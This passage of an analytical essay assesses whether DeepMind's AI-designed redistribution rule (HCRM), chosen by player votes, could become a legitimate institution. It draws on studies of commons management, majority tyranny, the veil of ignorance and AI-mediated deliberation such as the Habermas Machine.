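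Their preferred solution is a natural field experiment, in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are being studied. Nobody volunteers, so the results can't be skewed by who does. This works well for testing donation letters or prices in an online shop. It would be harder with HCRM, because people respond to a sharing rule only once they notice what it pays them, and few would accept a secret experiment with their income. A more realistic test would use people who already share a fund, such as the members of a cooperative. They would know about the study, but if the cooperative decided to take part, the study would include members who would never have volunteered on their own.

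### Rules that depend on the people under them

The Vancouver lawyers show that the same rules can last in one city and fail in another. Forest groups in Ethiopia may help explain why. Earlier work found that groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better. In *The Interdependence of Rules and Civic Values in Commons Management*, Rustagi returned to this programme with data on 51 groups and the rules they had made for themselves.

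In 2000 the regional government and a German development agency gave groups of herders the right to manage their own blocks of forest. The main threat was livestock, which ate the young trees. The agency counted young trees in 2005 and charged higher rent to groups with fewer. The average was 67 per hectare, but some groups had only 13 and others more than 165. Fewer than half of the groups had bylaws that restricted grazing.

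Rustagi measured conditional cooperation with a two-person public goods game, then compared both cooperation and the bylaws with the tree counts. Neither made a difference by itself. Groups did better when they had both, and an increase of one standard deviation in the combination went with 29 more young trees per hectare. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to cooperation alone an effect that appears only alongside rules.

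Interviews and the game suggest that bylaws gave conditional cooperators rules to enforce, and that their enforcement made the bylaws credible. Conditional cooperators in groups with bylaws spent twice as much time watching over the forest as those in groups without bylaws. They also expected others to contribute more and were almost certain that free riders would be punished.

Since the groups chose their own bylaws, those that adopted them may have differed in other ways. Rustagi checked this by looking at which trees had grown. Groups with both bylaws and cooperation had more young broadleaf trees, which livestock eat, but not more young conifers, which livestock avoid. The combination also showed no link with mature trees, which are too big for livestock to eat. Better soil or a better location would probably have helped all three kinds of trees. The sample is small, but the pattern is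 hard to explain unless the groups with both bylaws and cooperation kept animals out.

If sharing rules work in the same way, HCRM could succeed in one country and achieve little in another that adopted the same formula. People would have to check what others own, report those who hide it, and insist that they be penalised, even when they are neighbours. In DeepMind's game, the computer recorded every endowment and made every payout, so the players did not have to do this work.

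## From a majority's preference to a legitimate institution

Suppose HCRM had passed every empirical test, so that we knew it would work in a whole country and most people there would vote for it. A government that imposed it on this evidence would still have to justify it to everyone who preferred a different rule. Among DeepMind's players, 45.5% preferred the liberal egalitarian rule to HCRM.

### The argument from votes

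Koster and colleagues argue that using votes to set the AI system's objective avoids leaving that choice to researchers, who may be biased or unlike the rest of the population. They also point out that societies already use voting to choose representatives and decide policy.

This is a good reason to prefer votes to researchers' values, but a country can also use its existing legislature. An election binds people partly because everyone it binds can take part and can later vote the winners out. A forecast of a vote, however accurate, lets them do neither. Even if a polling company could predict every election perfectly, few people would let it install the winners without an election. Experiments that predicted majority support for HCRM would likewise only forecast a vote.

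Koster and colleagues write that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They separate developing a policy from implementing it, and leave implementation to elected representatives. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the fear of an "algocracy", where machines instead of citizens decide society's rules, and say that AI-designed mechanisms are not ready for real use, especially in redistribution and public health. On this view, votes in the game can justify putting a rule before a legislature. A rule that became law would get its authority from the legislature, whose members would have to decide how much weight to give the votes.

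### When the majority can do without the minority

A method that maximises votes may produce rules that serve a majority at a minority's expense, a problem often called the tyranny of the majority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it less serious for redistribution, because they chose endowments to match real income distributions, in which poorer people outnumber richer ones.

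The head player in the game also had some protection that did not come from the vote. When real head players stopped contributing under the mechanism trained on rational players, the tail players became poorer too.

A poor minority has much less to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and one has 2, and everyone who gets anything back contributes all their coins.

| Rule | Each richer player ends with | Poorer player ends with | Average |
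|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal egalitarian | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Nothing for the poorer player | 16 | 2 | 12.5 |

If these players vote by their own payouts, as DeepMind's players mostly did, they reject the liberal egalitarian rule by three votes to one. The richer players also lose nothing if the rule goes further and cuts the poorer player off. DeepMind did not test groups like this, but in a real country, people who can earn very little because of illness or disability are in a similar position to the poorer player.

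Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws often protect them. For example, the system could maximise *V* + *λL*, where *V* is the number of votes, *L* is what the worst-off player ends with and *λ* is the weight given to protection. In the group above, the libertarian rule scores 3 + 3.2*λ* and the liberal egalitarian rule scores 1 + 12.8*λ*, so the latter scores higher if *λ* is above about 0.21.

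The players' votes cannot determine *λ*, because a self-interested majority would set it to zero. Someone with a view about fairness has to choose it, which voting was meant to avoid. Countries face the same problem with basic rights, and many require more than a simple majority to change them. Designers could take *λ* from a constitution that has such a rule, but the protection it gives would then rest on that constitution and not on the votes in the game.

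### A vote without discussion

Tacchetti and colleagues say that training an AI system on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They mention partial remedies, such as choosing stakeholders carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules and selecting representatives by lot.

Players in DeepMind's experiment could not talk to one another. A head player who thought HCRM's threshold was too high could vote against the rule, but the ballot did not record why. The head player also could not propose a lower threshold, so the other players never found out whether they would have accepted one.

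Discussion can change a formula as well as people's opinions of it. The 2026 essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the USA revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether it was unfair to the elderly and to some demographic groups. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a ten-variable formula replaced it, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the change.

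A defender of Democratic AI can reply that the game is only a first stage and that public debate can follow. This reply works if the debate can still change the rule. A legislature that lowered HCRM's threshold would have a rule that nobody had voted on, but researchers could test the amended version on new players in far less than 20 years. The method could be quite useful for finding out quickly what an amendment does.

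### When people know that an AI designed the rule

DeepMind's players did not know that an AI system had designed one of the two rules they voted on, so their votes cannot count as consent to an AI-designed rule. Knowing this might not have put them off, since Koster and colleagues note that people often trust AI with tasks they consider too complex for a person. HCRM, the AI-designed rule, would lose its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule if about 8% of its supporters changed sides and nobody switched the other way. To lose its lead over strict egalitarian sharing in the same way, it would need to lose about 24% of its supporters.

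The closest evidence comes from experiments on what people consider acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate each way of splitting £10 between two people was. In one condition a person chose the split, and in the other that person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would say. They rated an equal split highest in both conditions, but rated eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model chose them.

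The gap for the equal split was 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, less than a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers. In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, participants did not object more when a language model refused an unfair offer on someone's behalf than when a person did. HCRM divides money and penalises free riders, so people might object more to its dividing money than to its penalising free riders. However, the model in these experiments acted for one of the two people, and people may judge a neutral referee less harshly.

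People also seem wary of AI in politics when they only read about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising arguments, and randomly assigned each task to a human or an AI system. Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, so using AI could change who takes part.

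These respondents had not tried the AI system, and nothing depended on their answers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some did not discuss it. Participants preferred the AI system's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they gave. However, advice is easier to ignore than a sharing rule.

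None of these studies shows how players would vote on HCRM if they knew where it came from. Researchers could find out cheaply by repeating the vote and telling half of the groups about its origin beforehand.

### Explaining a rule and contesting it

People who lose money under a rule can challenge it only if someone can tell them what it is. This is partly why Koster and colleagues gave their system, HCRM, no memory, which lets a two-dimensional plot show the whole rule. They accept that HCRM is more complicated than the philosophers' rules but say people can still put it into words. The lack of memory also helps privacy, because the system cannot track a player's record.

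This description is simple because the three tail players in the game have equal endowments. With four different endowments, the plot would need a dimension for each player's contribution. A rule for a country with thousands of income levels could be impossible to plot.

Describing a rule is also easier than justifying it. Suppose a citizen contributes 45% of her endowment, receives almost nothing and asks why. An official can tell her that the threshold is about half of her endowment. If she asks why it isn't 40%, the official can say only that simulated players cast more votes for the rule with the higher threshold. A minister who sets a tax threshold can give a reason the citizen can dispute, such as protecting people on low wages.

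One solution is to treat the network as a source of ideas and write a simpler rule by hand. Koster and colleagues later did this for the shared pool that could run out. Players found the simple rule fairer, although it produced a smaller surplus. Tacchetti and colleagues say that transparency gives social policies legitimacy, and that there may be a fundamental trade-off between how powerful an AI system is and how well people can understand it. When people cannot opt out of a rule, it seems reasonable to accept some loss of income in exchange for a rule they can argue about.

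### Choosing a principle behind a veil

Players in the game mostly voted according to their own payouts, and they knew they would keep their endowments after the vote. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to remove this kind of self-interest. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it.

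In the group with endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2 coins, a player who is equally likely to get any of the four can expect 12.8 coins under both the libertarian and the liberal egalitarian rule. This removes the majority's reason to prefer the libertarian rule, and anyone who dislikes risk or inequality will choose the liberal egalitarian one.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of very different quality. An AI assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew which field they had, and others chose after.

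| Study | People | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic version with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested the trees in a video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles had no description, only the labels A and B | No significant effect |

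An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 50% of people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, 72% would do so behind the veil. The first study's large figure is very imprecise, and the two biggest studies are a better guide.

Participants then received a new field at random and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose money by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. A choice made in ignorance is a more legitimate basis for binding people if they still accept it once they know their position. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so keeping the principle cost participants nothing.

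Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drove the choices more than attitudes to risk did. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for risk attitudes. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to call that choice fair.

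The veil of ignorance fixes the game's most serious weakness as a test of fairness, and DeepMind could easily add it by redrawing the endowments after the vote. The fifth study suggests that players would also need a description of each rule. DeepMind's players had no such descriptions, which may have made them less likely to think about fairness.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The participants came from a British online sample, the other three members of each group were bots, and there were only two principles to choose from. The assistant also gave people extra trees without taking any from others, whereas redistribution takes money from someone. And people behind the veil still disagreed. Each participant chose alone for the whole group, so the experiment did not test how to combine their choices, and a society that combined them by majority vote would again have a losing minority.

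### Deliberation with an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) let participants give reasons. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, then uses one language model to draft many possible group statements and another to predict how each member would rank them. It combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading statements. The members rank these, write criticisms of the winner and receive revised versions.

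In 75 groups, one person acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% after deliberation. Participants who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

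The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Minorities therefore had some influence on the text, whereas DeepMind's outvoted players never had any influence on HCRM. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

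Tessler and colleagues tested the system in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, groups of participants discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, which real citizens' assemblies usually have.

| | Vote on HCRM | Choice behind the veil | AI-mediated deliberation |
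|---|---|---|---|
| Participants know their own position | Yes | No | Yes |
| They can influence one another with reasons | No | No | Yes, in writing |
| They know that AI is involved | No | Yes | Yes |
| They can change the options | No | No | Yes, through criticism |
| Money depends on the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representative sample | No | No | In the assembly |
| People in a group | 4 | 4, including 3 bots | Usually 5 |

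Deliberation fixes more of the game's weaknesses than the veil does, but it gives up the game's main strength, because people risk nothing by endorsing a statement and don't have to live under it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* asks whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and warns that some might misstate their views to sway the result in their favor. It describes the system's statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, much as Koster and colleagues describe HCRM.

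The small groups are a problem here too. The essay suggests that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten and that the system would then merge the tables' statements in stages, but merging may lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than it represented the rest. These models lacked the Habermas Machine's special training, but the result is a reason not to assume that the machine's fairness in groups of five extends to 1,000 people.

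*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own conclusions. Habermas, on this reading, did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. But DeepMind's researchers chose agreement as the goal, so the participants' approval, like the players' votes, doesn't free the system from its designers' values.

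*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with real money, in which 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Language models that joined the live discussions as facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. These were general-purpose models given instructions, and each discussion lasted only five minutes. All groups also knew that agreeing would give them more influence over the money, so they already had a reason to agree.

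Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make participation more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues found this shift in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. But participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the result. A government with such a system could not use participants' approval to detect steering, and would have to compare their decisions with those of groups without an AI facilitator.
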